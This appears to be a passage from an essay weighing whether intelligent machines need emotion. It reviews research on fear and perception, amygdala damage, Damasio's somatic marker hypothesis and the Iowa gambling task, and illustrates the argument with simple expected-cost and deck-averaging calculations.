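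Fear changed accuracy by making people perform worse on the side where no face had appeared, and this drop was larger in anxious people. Barbot and Carrasco also cite work in which attention of this kind made people better at seeing fine detail but worse at seeing rapid changes, with fearful faces increasing both effects. A robot that copied this mechanism would be better at some visual tasks and worse at others.

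### Damage to the amygdala

Changing people's emotions can show that emotion influences perception, but studying people with brain damage can show whether perception loses anything without emotion. Much of this research uses the "attentional blink", in which people who have to report two words from a rapid stream often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first. *Early cortical facilitation for emotionally arousing targets during the attentional blink* (Keil, Ihssen and Heim, 2006) found that people were more likely to report the second word if it was emotionally arousing, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

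In *Lesions of the human amygdala impair enhanced perception of emotionally salient events*, Anderson and Phelps (2001) tested how well people with brain damage could report unpleasant and neutral words. Healthy people were better at reporting the unpleasant words, but S.P., a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides, was not. S.P.'s advantage for unpleasant words was smaller than that of every healthy person in the comparison. This seemed to show that the amygdala gives emotional events priority in perception.

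Ten years later, *Automatic relevance detection in the absence of a functional amygdala* (Bach, Talmi and colleagues, 2011) reported a different result in 34-year-old identical twins. A rare genetic disease had damaged the amygdala on both sides of each twin's brain but left the surrounding areas largely intact. The twins watched German words appear at ten per second and tried to recall the two printed in white. Like healthy people, they recalled more of the unpleasant words. The researchers estimated that between 40% and 53% of healthy people would show a smaller recall advantage for unpleasant words than the twins did, so the twins were close to average.

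The result comes from only two patients and is less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated a combined p-value of 0.02 for the twins' advantage by multiplying the twins' separate p-values. This makes the result look stronger than it is, since two unremarkable p-values of 0.2 would give 0.04. Fisher's method, a standard correction, turns a product of 0.02 into a p-value of about 0.10. The comparison with healthy people is better evidence, although its margin of error only rules out the twins being in roughly the bottom quarter.

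Bach and colleagues suggest two reasons why S.P. differed from the twins. Surgery at age 48 had removed part of S.P.'s right temporal lobe, including areas that process vision, so the amygdala may not have been the cause. Alternatively, the amygdala may be necessary in adults, but other areas can take over its function if the damage happens early enough, as it did in the twins. Anderson and Phelps blamed the amygdala because damage on the right side alone did not remove the advantage in other patients, while damage on the left did, and S.P.'s visible damage on the left was confined to the amygdala.

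Other studies suggest that the amygdala has a more specific role. *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces* describes an adolescent with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain who turned attention to fearful faces quickly but moved it away too soon. In *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat*, Dal Monte and colleagues (2015) found that monkeys paid less attention to threatening faces after researchers damaged the amygdala. But monkeys with such damage paid as much attention as healthy monkeys to images they had learned to associate with a reward, according to *Attention to Stimuli of Learned versus Innate Biological Value*.

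These results support one part of Pessoa's thesis and weaken another. If visual areas and other structures can give emotional events priority without the amygdala, then emotional processing is spread across the brain, as Pessoa holds. But the twins had average intelligence and scored normally on tests of verbal memory and flexible thinking. Their limited weaknesses were mainly in concentration and in listing words by their first letter, though one twin also had difficulty remembering figures. A person can evidently lose a part of the brain that is important for emotion and keep most of their ability to think.

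### Mood and object recognition

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Moshe Bar have proposed that affect helps people recognise objects from the start. *Are visual impairments responsible for emotion decoding deficits in alcohol-dependence?* describes the steps they propose. A blurry version of the scene reaches the orbitofrontal cortex before the person has recognised anything. This region guesses what the object is and whether it was good or bad in the past, and begins to prepare the body to act. It sends the guess back to the visual areas, which use it to complete the recognition. Someone who sees a long, curved shape in the grass might therefore tense up before recognising it as a snake, and the tension would be part of how they recognised it.

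To test a related idea, Panichello and colleagues, including Barrett and Bar, used pictures and music to put ten people in a pleasant mood and ten in an unpleasant one. Everyone then looked at line drawings of everyday objects and decided as quickly as possible whether each object would fit in a shoebox. People in the unpleasant mood answered faster and were just as accurate (83.0% correct, against 82.9%). Their brains also began responding to the drawings sooner, on average across the visual and emotional areas measured.

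The comparison had no neutral-mood group, so it could not show whether bad moods sped people up or good moods slowed them down. The groups were also small. The researchers partly dealt with this by following each person over time, and found that people answered more slowly when they reported feeling better. When people felt worse, more information also flowed from the orbitofrontal cortex to an object-recognition area, as expected under Barrett and Bar's hypothesis. But the link between mood and the timing of brain responses did not appear within individuals.

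These findings show that mood can influence recognition, but not that recognition requires affect. Both groups recognised the objects about equally well. The philosophy paper *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* accepts Barrett and Bar's view that emotional processing is critical to normal vision, but the mood experiment tested only whether more or less pleasant feelings make a difference. To test whether emotional processing is critical, researchers would need people who had no affective response to the objects.

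### Seeing, attending and judging

In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl examined claims that beliefs, desires and emotions change what people see, and concluded that nobody had shown such an effect convincingly. In their view, most experiments had changed something else, such as where people directed their attention, what they remembered, how they judged what they saw or what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear.

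One of Firestone and Scholl's experiments shows how an effect on judgement can look like an effect on seeing. Other researchers had found that people who recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study but asked people to pick the grey patch that matched the room's brightness. If guilt made everything look darker, it would darken the patches too, and the two changes would cancel out. People with guilty memories still chose darker patches, so guilt must have affected their answers without changing how bright things looked.

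The experiments on fearful faces hold up better. The tests with upside-down faces rule out simple differences between the images as the explanation, and the half-second delay makes it unlikely that people merely preferred to report the side with the fearful face. But Barbot and Carrasco themselves think that fear works by increasing the effect of attention. Firestone and Scholl consider this kind of effect no more surprising than people seeing different things when they move their eyes. The 2006 finding is harder to explain this way because fear helped wherever people's attention was, although a fearful face might make people more alert to everything.

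Fearful faces do not seem to be inherently easier to see. Webb and Hibbard (2019), in *The effect of facial expression on contrast sensitivity*, found that people needed the same amount of contrast to detect a face whatever its expression. Attention also affects emotional processing. *Emotions and personality traits as high-level factors in visual attention* reports that Pessoa and colleagues found that the amygdala's different responses to fearful, happy and neutral faces depended on how much attention people could give the faces.

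For Pessoa, an effect through attention still counts as evidence of merging, because attention is one of the processes that emotion is supposed to be merged with. The distinction matters more to an engineer, who can give a robot an ordinary vision system and a separate part that directs it if emotion only affects where and how closely the robot looks, but has to connect the two much more closely if emotion changes how the vision system recognises objects. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* describes a similar choice between theories: unconscious affect might only make an object more noticeable or give it more weight in a decision, or it might make the object itself look more pleasant or unpleasant. Most of the evidence from fearful faces is compatible with the design in which a separate part directs vision.

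### Whether emotion needs thought, or thought needs emotion

An older dispute concerned whether emotion depends on thought. In 1980, the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like or fear something before they have worked out what it is. In an earlier experiment, he and William Kunst-Wilson showed people irregular shapes for a thousandth of a second each. People later saw each shape next to a new one. When asked which one they had seen before, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but when asked which one they liked better, they chose the old shape 60% of the time. Zajonc concluded that affect and cognition are partly independent systems.

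Richard Lazarus replied that every emotion requires an appraisal of what a situation means for the person. The appraisal can be fast, unconscious and incomplete, so people may have evaluated a shape even if they do not recognise it. Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "cognition". Even the liking for familiar shapes depends on cognition if the word covers any processing of information from the senses, but if it covers only conscious recognition, Zajonc's experiment shows that people can like a shape without it.

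Neither Zajonc's position nor Lazarus's helps to show that machines need emotion. If Zajonc was right, emotion and thought can work separately to some extent. If Lazarus was right, emotion depends on thought, but thought might still work without emotion.

Panksepp (2003) gives six reasons for distinguishing affective from cognitive processes in mammals. For instance, affective states feel good or bad, are controlled more by areas below the cortex, and develop differently as an animal grows up. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer entrepreneur and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins holds that the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, is the organ of intelligence and that the parts responsible for emotion are connected to it but distinct. He therefore thinks that AI without emotion is possible and would be simpler to build.

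Hawkins and Pessoa disagree about the anatomy of the brain, but both use it to decide what machines need. The brain's dense two-way connections make Hawkins's division between emotion and thought look too neat. Still, a machine might not need emotion even if a brain does. For example, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often have normal intelligence scores but poor judgement in daily life. These people grew up with a human brain and then lost part of it, so their difficulties may not show how a machine built without emotion would perform.

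### From brains to machines

To get from the neuroscience to a conclusion about machines, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

1. In the human brain, emotion is entangled with perception and thought.
2. Damage to the emotional processes damages perception and thought.
3. Any system with the same abilities must be organised in the same way.
4. So a machine with those abilities must have emotion throughout its design.

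There is good evidence that emotion is entangled with perception and thought in the brain. The evidence from brain damage is mixed, since the effects depend on which area is missing and perhaps on when the person lost it. But even perfect evidence on both points would not show that systems without brains need emotion-like processes. That conclusion depends on the premise that the same abilities require the same organisation, which experiments on people cannot establish.

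Evolution gives one reason to doubt that emotion can be separated from perception and thought in the brain. Natural selection modifies what an animal already has instead of starting again. Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, describes emotional control as a specialised form of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps variables such as blood sugar within safe limits. Animals regulated their bodies long before they could plan. When planning evolved, it had to work with the existing system, and the two may be entangled for that reason alone, which would not constrain an engineer building an artificial planner.

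Comparing species would be a better test than studying one. Crows and some other birds can use tools and plan ahead without the layered neocortex of mammals, so these abilities don't require that layout. But birds, mammals and octopuses all have dopamine and serotonin, and all have to find food and avoid predators. Their brains might all merge emotion with thought because intelligence requires it, or because they evolved from animals that already had such signals and needs. No known intelligent animal lacks affect, but they all evolved their intelligence from ancestors that already had affect.

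Hardware gives another reason for doubt. Gros emphasises that neuromodulators work differently from ordinary signals between nerve cells. In a simple model, the activity of a cell is

activity = 1 / (1 + e^−(gain × input − threshold))

A neuromodulator changes a cell's gain or threshold, and therefore how the cell responds to every input, whereas an ordinary signal adds to the input. Suppose the gain and threshold are both 2. An input of 0.5 produces an activity of 0.27, and an input of 1.5 produces 0.73. If a neuromodulator lowers the threshold to 1, the same inputs produce 0.50 and 0.88. The cell now responds to the weak input almost twice as strongly, although nothing in the outside world has changed.

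In the brain, this signal is also diffuse, so it affects whole regions and cannot target individual cells. Gros argues that designs without diffuse control may be useful but will not produce "true synthetic emotions". Diffuse control may be a reasonable condition for resembling the emotions of animals, but it is less convincing as a condition for intelligence, because a program can change the threshold of one unit, a thousand units or all of them, whichever works best. Brains may broadcast the signal widely because releasing a chemical is an efficient way to reach many cells.

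The model also bears on the claim that no separate part should produce emotion. A programmer could store the threshold as one number that a single small routine sets and every component reads. Emotion would then affect the whole system, but the programmer could still find, adjust or delete it. Pessoa also requires each component to influence the emotion and every computation to include the significance of things. An engineer could meet the first requirement by letting every component report to the routine. Experiments comparing the two designs could test whether a robot would work better if each component did its own evaluating.

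Arbib and Fellous agree that emotion and cognition are hard to separate in brains, but they do not assume that the same is true of other systems. Because machines work so differently from brains, they look for a description of emotion by its functions, one that does not depend on what a system is made of or how it evolved. Under this approach, engineers can take ideas for useful mechanisms from the brain but are free to find other ways to perform the same functions.

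Unlike Pessoa, the philosopher Henry Moss concludes in *Genes, affect, and reason* (2016) that autonomous robots will have an intelligence "nothing like" that of humans. Moss discusses the common view that robots need something like affect to filter their experience, because they could never evaluate every possibility by reasoning alone. But affect in living things is an aspect of evolved biological systems and goes back to single cells moving towards or away from things. Moss takes the biology as seriously as Pessoa does, and his argument suggests that engineers may be unable to copy human affect.

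The premise about organisation also depends on what counts as the same abilities. *Emotion in Future Intelligent Machines* calls stronger integration of emotion critical for machines that can tackle real-world problems. Three years later, *Modeling Emotion to Enable Intelligent Behavior in Robots* (Belkaïd and Pessoa, 2023) calls it critical for "intelligent, human-like behavior". The later claim is easier to defend, because a robot that behaved like a person in every respect would have to hesitate, panic and hold grudges, and something in it would have to produce that behaviour. But a machine can solve real-world problems without behaving like a person, so this argument does not support the earlier claim.

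The brain is still some evidence about how to design AI well. If the importance of things influences what every intelligent animal sees and remembers, engineers have a reason to try the same in AI. But facts about human anatomy cannot settle arguments based on limits that apply to any agent, such as Gros's argument in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*.

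### Robots on Mars and a car in the desert

Pessoa's examples are meant to show what a robot without emotion would get wrong. In the Aeon essay, a team of robots exploring Mars has to reach a destination, find another way if something blocks the path, and decide which materials matter most if time is short. In another example, an unreliable car breaks down in the desert during the hottest part of the day, and the driver needs a quick fix to reach the next town. An android that did not perceive the situation as stressful might spend hours looking for the best repair.

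*Getting Emotional*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, replied that the robots on Mars could do all this without emotion. It is also possible to understand calmly that a situation is urgent, and panic could stop the driver from finding or carrying out a solution.

A short calculation shows how an android could treat the breakdown as urgent. Suppose a quick fix takes 20 minutes and has a 10% chance of failing before the next town, while a proper repair takes four hours and has a 1% chance of failing. Let a failure cost 100 points and each hour in the heat cost 10. Then the expected costs are:

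quick fix = 0.10 × 100 + ⅓ × 10 ≈ 13

proper repair = 0.01 × 100 + 4 × 10 = 41

The android chooses the quick fix. The penalty for each hour of waiting represents the urgency. If the car had broken down outside a cool garage, where that penalty was only 1 point, the total penalty would be about 10 points for the quick fix and 5 for the proper repair, so the android would choose the proper repair.

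Pessoa could reply that the calculation ignores how the android thinks of the quick fix and how much time it loses considering other repairs. A worried driver immediately looks around for tape and remembers the last time a hose burst. To match this, the android would need to account for lost time when it searches for repairs as well as when it chooses one. It could stop planning after five minutes, recall short repairs before long ones and look first for tools within reach. This is close to what Pessoa asks for, because the importance of time would then affect planning, memory and perception. But the android wouldn't need to be in a state that outlasts the emergency or lose any control over its attention.

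The penalty placed on an hour is affect in the widest sense, but it lacks the persistence and generality that Adolphs requires of an emotion. The examples show that a capable robot must take urgency into account in much of its processing, but not that it needs the further features that make human urgency emotional.

The blog Conscious Entities also discusses the idea, which Sloman traced to Hume, that an agent has to want something before it can act. It argues that a few simple drives, such as survival and avoiding pain, would generate all the other goals an agent needs. A reader who commented on the post disagreed that these drives could be separated from emotion. The reader argued that an agent able to change its own motivations at will might switch them off, so an intelligent machine would need motivations that its reasoning could not alter, and that these are what people call emotions.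 This danger is real for a machine that can edit its own program, but an engineer could address it by storing the goals where the planner can read them without being able to rewrite them. This would protect unemotional goals, such as a list of delivery addresses, as well as it would protect a fear of death.

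## Bodily feelings and decision-making: the somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is in the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Such damage often spares intelligence but harms everyday judgement. Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on emotional signals that represent the state of the body. People who think machines need emotion often cite such patients, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has mentioned one when discussing value functions.

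### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes people who were intelligent and successful before they suffered prefrontal damage. Afterwards they had trouble planning a working day and the years ahead, and they lost money and social standing through their choices of friends, business partners and activities. Yet their IQ scores, memory and language were normal, and they did as well as other people on tests of attention and logic. In the laboratory, they still knew how people are supposed to behave.

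One patient, EVR or Elliot, lost this region on both sides of the brain because of a tumour. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) note in their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, that EVR's reasoning was normal on laboratory tests and better than normal on many. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848 but could not hold down a job afterwards, although at least one critic disputes Damasio's account of him.

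Damasio's patients also had trouble expressing and feeling emotion. Since nothing else seemed to explain their decisions, he inferred that this impairment was an important part of the cause.

To measure that loss, Damasio's team recorded skin conductance, which rises when something arousing makes a person sweat slightly. They compared healthy people, people with damage outside the frontal lobes and people with ventromedial damage. The ventromedial patients could still produce the response, since all three groups reacted normally to loud noises, but they did not react to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes. Inattention may partly explain this, because Dunn and colleagues report that the patients reacted more when researchers told them to look at the pictures carefully.

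### How a bodily signal could steer a choice

Suppose someone once lost their savings to a charming business partner, and an equally charming stranger now proposes a new venture. In Damasio's theory, the person's decision involves four steps:

1. The earlier loss has left a link in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex between this kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it, such as a tight stomach.
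2. The new proposal activates the link. The amygdala and other structures recreate part of that bodily state, and the brain senses the change.
3. The sensation occurs together with the thought of joining the venture and marks that option as bad. This signal is the somatic marker ("somatic" means "of the body").
4. The person rejects the option or looks at it more closely, and then reasons about whatever options remain.

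A good outcome leaves a positive marker in the same way. People may notice a marker as a gut feeling, or it may influence them without their noticing.

Damasio also allows for a shortcut, the "as if" loop, in which the brain areas that sense the body take on the pattern a bodily reaction would produce, although the body has not changed. He thinks people may use this loop more often than the one that runs through the body. The shortcut would be faster, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone whose body shows no reaction might still have a marker.

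In this theory, markers reduce the number of options a person has to reason about, but they do not replace reasoning. Without them, the options all look about equally good, so the person has to work through the advantages and disadvantages of each one or choose on impulse. Damasio saw both patterns in his patients.

### The Iowa gambling task

The patients did so well on standard tests that researchers had no way to measure their problem in the laboratory. In 1994, Damasio, his colleague Antoine Bechara and two others published a card game designed to do this, now called the Iowa gambling task. Each player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Players do not know how long the game will last or what the decks contain. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a penalty. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing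 the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the first ten cards of each deck, which add up as follows:

| Deck | Paid on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One of $1,250, on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One of $250, on the tenth card | +$250 |

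The first experiment compared six ventromedial patients with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks, then gradually settled on C and D by about halfway through. The patients kept taking most of their cards from A and B until they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. EVR played several times and never improved.

Bechara and Damasio then measured skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat slightly in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. Patients reacted normally when they lost money but showed no such response before choosing a card. This is what Damasio's theory predicts if the patients can still feel a loss but cannot use past losses to mark a choice as dangerous.

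The patients might instead have cared too much about rewards or too little about penalties. To test this, the group designed a version in which the good decks had larger immediate penalties but even larger rewards later. The patients still chose badly, although they would now have done better by seeking large rewards. Bechara and Damasio concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future consequences of their choices, whether good or bad.

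### When players know which decks are good

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) tested whether the bodily signal comes before conscious knowledge. The researchers stopped ten healthy players and six patients after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew and felt about the game. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by card 50 and could explain which decks were good by card 80. The researchers reported that these players had begun to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, while still saying they had no idea what was going on.

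About 30% of the healthy players in the experiment could never explain the decks but played well anyway. Half of the patients could explain them but kept choosing badly.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions had missed much of what the players knew. People may keep a tentative idea to themselves when asked to describe everything they know. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

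Maia and McClelland's study also changed the definition of a good choice. Decks A and B look better at first, so a player who prefers them early on may be responding sensibly to the evidence. Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. Each time they asked, from card 20 onwards, most players knew that one of these decks was best. Players showed this knowledge more reliably in their answers than in their choices, and those who chose well could almost always give figures that justified the choice.

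The two groups played similarly, although the detailed questions could have taught the players something. The group with the questionnaire took an average of 63.6 cards from decks C and D and the other group took 58.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the theory requires an emotional signal to assist the decision, however much the person knows, but does not require the signal to be unconscious. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweat response, patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat before choosing them. However, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* had emphasised unconscious guidance much more, and Dunn and colleagues consider the reply a partial retreat.

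Maia and McClelland (2005) replied with a further analysis of their data. On every measure, at least 80% of their players knew by card 50 that C and D were the good decks. They also pointed out that the 1997 experiment had found no statistically significant difference in sweating between good and bad decks before the hunch stage, which began at about card 50. Sweating could therefore result from knowing which decks are risky. In the patients, the damage might have stopped this knowledge from affecting either sweating or choice.

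Maia and McClelland did not record skin conductance, so the argument about timing compares different players who answered different questions. They also acknowledged that having knowledge does not prove that people use it, and suggested giving players a second task to occupy conscious reasoning. When another group did this with 75 people, those who also had to produce random numbers learned the game about as fast as those who did not. But in a harder version of the game, people who had to remember a string of digits made worse choices and no longer showed the early sweat response. Dunn and colleagues therefore call the evidence from second tasks mixed.

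### What the sweat response measures

Skin conductance shows that a person is aroused, but not whether they expect something good or bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have the more variable payoffs, so players might sweat because the next card is unpredictable. Tomb and colleagues (2002) tested this by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now sweated more before choosing from them.

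Damasio's group replied that this bodily response could be a positive marker, or that it could be a warning of a large penalty and the players had consciously overruled it. Either is possible, but if the same response can favour taking a card or avoiding it, the brain needs another signal to tell the two cases apart. Maia and McClelland note that the group had not found one.

The sweat response also does not seem necessary for learning the game. In a study of 96 students playing a modified version, only the best third sweated more before choosing from bad decks. The middle third learned to choose well without this difference in skin conductance or heart rate. Some other bodily signal might have helped them, since Damasio's theory also includes signals from the muscles and internal organs.

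Healthy players do not avoid the bad decks as consistently as early reports suggested. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Maia and McClelland's students. Those who answered the original questions took an average of 27.0 cards from deck B, almost as many as from the good deck D (28.0), but only 14.4 from deck A, although A and B lose the same amount. Students who answered the detailed questionnaire also took more cards from B than from A.

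Chiu and colleagues conclude that players respond mainly to how often they win. They report that 58 of the 86 articles in a cross-cultural review of the task fit this pattern. Both sides of the debate have trouble explaining it, because a warning signal from the body or accurate knowledge of the averages should make people less fond of a deck that loses money.

### A losing deck that starts well

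A player who takes cards only from deck B wins $100 eight times in a row before losing $1,250. Anyone who prefers this deck at first has to change their mind later. The patients might therefore have trouble with reversal learning, which means changing a response after it stops bringing rewards.

In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes saw one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. Touching one pattern won a point, and touching the other lost a point. After the patients had learned this, the experimenters reversed which pattern won. The patients could report that the rule had changed but often went on touching the pattern that now lost points. Those who had more difficulty with the reversal tended to be more impaired in everyday life.

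Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, applied this idea to the gambling task. They changed only the order of the cards, so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Maia and McClelland report that ventromedial patients then did about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah concluded that trouble with reversal learning largely explains these patients' poor results on the original task. It did not explain the poor results of patients with damage higher up on the sides of the frontal lobes.

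This is strong evidence against the original interpretation. If patients could not use past losses to guide their choices, they should also have failed when the cards came in a different order. Maia and McClelland add that the task does not require players to think far ahead, because any penalty arrives with the card that causes it. A card from deck A loses $25 on average, so even a player who cared only about the next card should avoid that deck.

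Bechara and colleagues argue that trouble with reversal supports their theory, because people need an emotional "stop" signal before they can drop a habit that used to be rewarded. They add that the patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often. In a mathematical model of the choices, the patients relied mainly on the most recent outcome. This could explain why they return to deck B. Nine of its ten cards win $100, so a player who remembers only the last card will usually judge the deck to be good.

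The stop signal may not have to involve the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. Maia and McClelland note that damage to the part of the striatum that receives this connection also impairs reversal learning. A signal on this route could change a person's choice without going through the body or the brain areas that sense it.

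### Players with little feedback from the body

Studying people who lack bodily feedback is a more direct way to test whether it matters. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and other automatic functions degenerate, usually from middle age. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that people with this condition were unimpaired on the gambling task. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients chose better than the healthy comparison group, so the small number of patients cannot explain the lack of impairment. The patients also performed normally on tests of recognising facial expressions and understanding other people's thoughts, and scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

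Heims and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been protected by "as if" representations built up before they became ill. But another study of 15 people with the same condition found less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which help represent the state of the body. If the "as if" loop depends on these areas, one would expect at least some impairment.

People whose spinal cords had been severed at the neck also did as well as healthy people on the task. In one study, 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves did slightly worse than healthy people, but this result had appeared only as a conference abstract when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review.

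None of these conditions removes all bodily feedback. In a person with a severed spinal cord, facial muscles and hormones can still send signals to the brain, and the "as if" loop might make up for the lost feedback. Dunn and colleagues therefore think the theory is almost impossible to disprove by studying such patients. They conclude that the gambling task can no longer serve as major evidence for somatic markers, although they find reasonable support for Damasio's account of which brain areas are involved.

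The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is harsher, regarding the theory as a weakened version of the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century proposal that emotional feelings come from sensing changes in one's own body. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* defends the theory, objecting that many critics seem to assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. That defence applies to the dispute about what players know, but does not explain why people with so little bodily feedback play well.

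### A program that only averages payoffs

A very simple program can also do well at the game. For each deck, it stores the number of cards it has taken and their average net payoff. After each card, it updates the average:

new average = old average + (payoff − old average) / number of cards from that deck

The program takes one card from each deck and then always chooses the deck with the highest average. If two decks are tied, it takes the one that comes first in the alphabet. Using the card order that Chiu and colleagues list, and assuming that the same pattern repeats every ten cards, the game goes as follows:

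| Cards taken | Average A | Average B | Average C | Average D | Next deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 | A |
| 6 | $50 | $100 | $50 | $50 | B |
| 14 | $50 | −$39 | $50 | $50 | A |
| 16 | $10 | −$39 | $50 | $50 | C |
| 34 | $10 | −$39 | $25 | $25 | C |

The program favors the bad decks at first, as people do. It leaves B after the $1,250 penalty, goes back to A for two cards, and then takes no more cards from the bad decks. It takes 86 of its 100 cards from C and D and finishes $1,900 ahead. The students in Maia and McClelland's two groups took about 59 and 64 cards from those decks.

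The program has some advantages over a student. It stores every payoff exactly and never picks an apparently worse deck just to learn more about it. But this lack of exploration is also a weakness. If the $250 penalty in deck D came on the first card, D's average would start at −$200 and the program would never try that deck again. Engineers usually fix this by making a program try an apparently worse option now and then. Maia and McClelland think similar exploration explains why students sometimes choose a deck they have just rated poorly.

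This shows that the task can be solved without a body, any representation of a body or a prediction about the distant future. A rough average for each deck is enough to choose well if it puts the decks in the right order, so players don't need to know the exact net results. Damasio's group had argued that players must sense which decks are good, because even people with excellent memories could not state those exact results.

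A defender could say that the stored average is a kind of somatic marker, because it comes from past outcomes and guides choices. If every learned rating counts as a marker, the claim that good choices require markers is close to Sloman's truism that an agent needs preferences. If a marker has to represent a bodily state, the program works without one. The "as if" loop makes this ambiguity worse, because the further the signal gets from the body, the more it resembles an ordinary stored value.

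### Choices with many options and no score

The gambling task is much easier than the decisions that ruined the patients' lives. It has four options, which a player can try about 25 times each, and it shows each result immediately in dollars. Someone choosing a business partner may have dozens of candidates and no chance to try each one repeatedly. The results may take years to appear, and the person may have no obvious way to weigh lost money against a lost friendship.

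Damasio designed the theory for decisions of this kind. Suppose a plan involves three decisions in a row, with ten options for each, giving 1,000 possible plans. If markers quickly rule out eight of the ten options at each step, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans remain, and a person can think about those carefully. But the markers can also rule out the best plan. If the right option has a 90% chance of surviving each step, the best plan has only a 73% chance of being among the eight.

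The averaging program could not do this, because it has no rating for an option until it has tried it. It would need ratings that carry over from similar cases, so that a bad experience with one evasive partner counted against the next. Damasio's markers would carry over, since they attach to kinds of situation. But a program could also learn to rate new options by their resemblance to old ones, without representing a body. The gambling task cannot show which method works better, because it uses the same four decks throughout.

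It also cannot show where the score should come from. The program receives its payoffs in dollars, while a person choosing a friend has to decide what counts as a gain. Damasio argues that social life is full of reward and punishment, and therefore of pain, pleasure and bodily regulation, so bodily states can serve as a common measure. He later proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies. A machine needs some way to compare outcomes, but this does not mean the measure has to be bodily.

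Emotional signals can also make decisions worse. In an investment game, patients with ventromedial damage did better than healthy people because earlier wins and losses affected their decisions less. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions can be disruptive and list when they help as a question for future research. The evidence from patients therefore does not show that more emotion generally leads to better choices.

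### Two abilities that fail together

Sloman's objection to Damasio's inference would remain even if every experiment had favoured Damasio. As Sloman reconstructs it, the argument is that intelligence requires emotion because frontal damage impairs both. But losing one shared mechanism could explain both impairments, just as a blown fuse can turn off both a lamp and a fridge although the fridge does not need the lamp.

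Maia and McClelland suggest that bodily responses and the control of choices may depend on different areas or connections within the ventromedial region. The anatomy makes this a serious possibility, because the region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas and a tumour or injury usually damages several at once. They point out that researchers have found such a division in the amygdala, where one part is involved in bodily and reflexive responses and another in controlling learned actions.

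Damasio can reply that the theory rests on more than the fact that two abilities fail together. It says that past outcomes give rise to a bodily signal, which then influences choice, and the experiments examined these steps. The patients reacted to penalties but not to the prospect of them, as the theory predicts. Some also knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway, which a missing emotional signal would explain.

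This reply makes the theory more plausible than Sloman's short version suggests. But a shared mechanism could produce the same pattern if it sends one signal to the sweat glands and another to the system that selects actions. Telling the two explanations apart would require disrupting the emotional signal alone and seeing whether choices got worse. The patients with autonomic failure come closest to this, and their choices did not get worse. Dunn and colleagues also describe a patient with frontal damage, RMB, who did badly on the gambling task despite normal emotional reactions to pictures. Neither case is decisive, since the "as if" loop may still have worked in the patients with autonomic failure, and RMB may have lacked markers specifically for the decks.

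The most valuable evidence for anyone designing a machine is that some patients could explain the game but not win it. The averaging program would behave similarly if an engineer disconnected its stored averages from the part that picks a deck. It could still print that C was the best deck while it went on taking cards from A. Repairing it would mean restoring the connection so that the averages controlled its choices again. That connection may well involve emotion in people, but in the program it is a single instruction to pick the deck with the highest average.

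## Reward, value and mood in learning

The averaging program did well at the gambling task partly because every card showed its payoff at once. In most problems, an agent has to act many times before it finds out how things went. A chess program might make 40 moves and then receive a single reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, often deals with this delay by comparing each estimate with the next one:

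error = reward + discount × value of next state − value of current state

new value of current state = old value + learning rate × error

A state is the situation the agent is in. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate sets how far each error moves the estimate.

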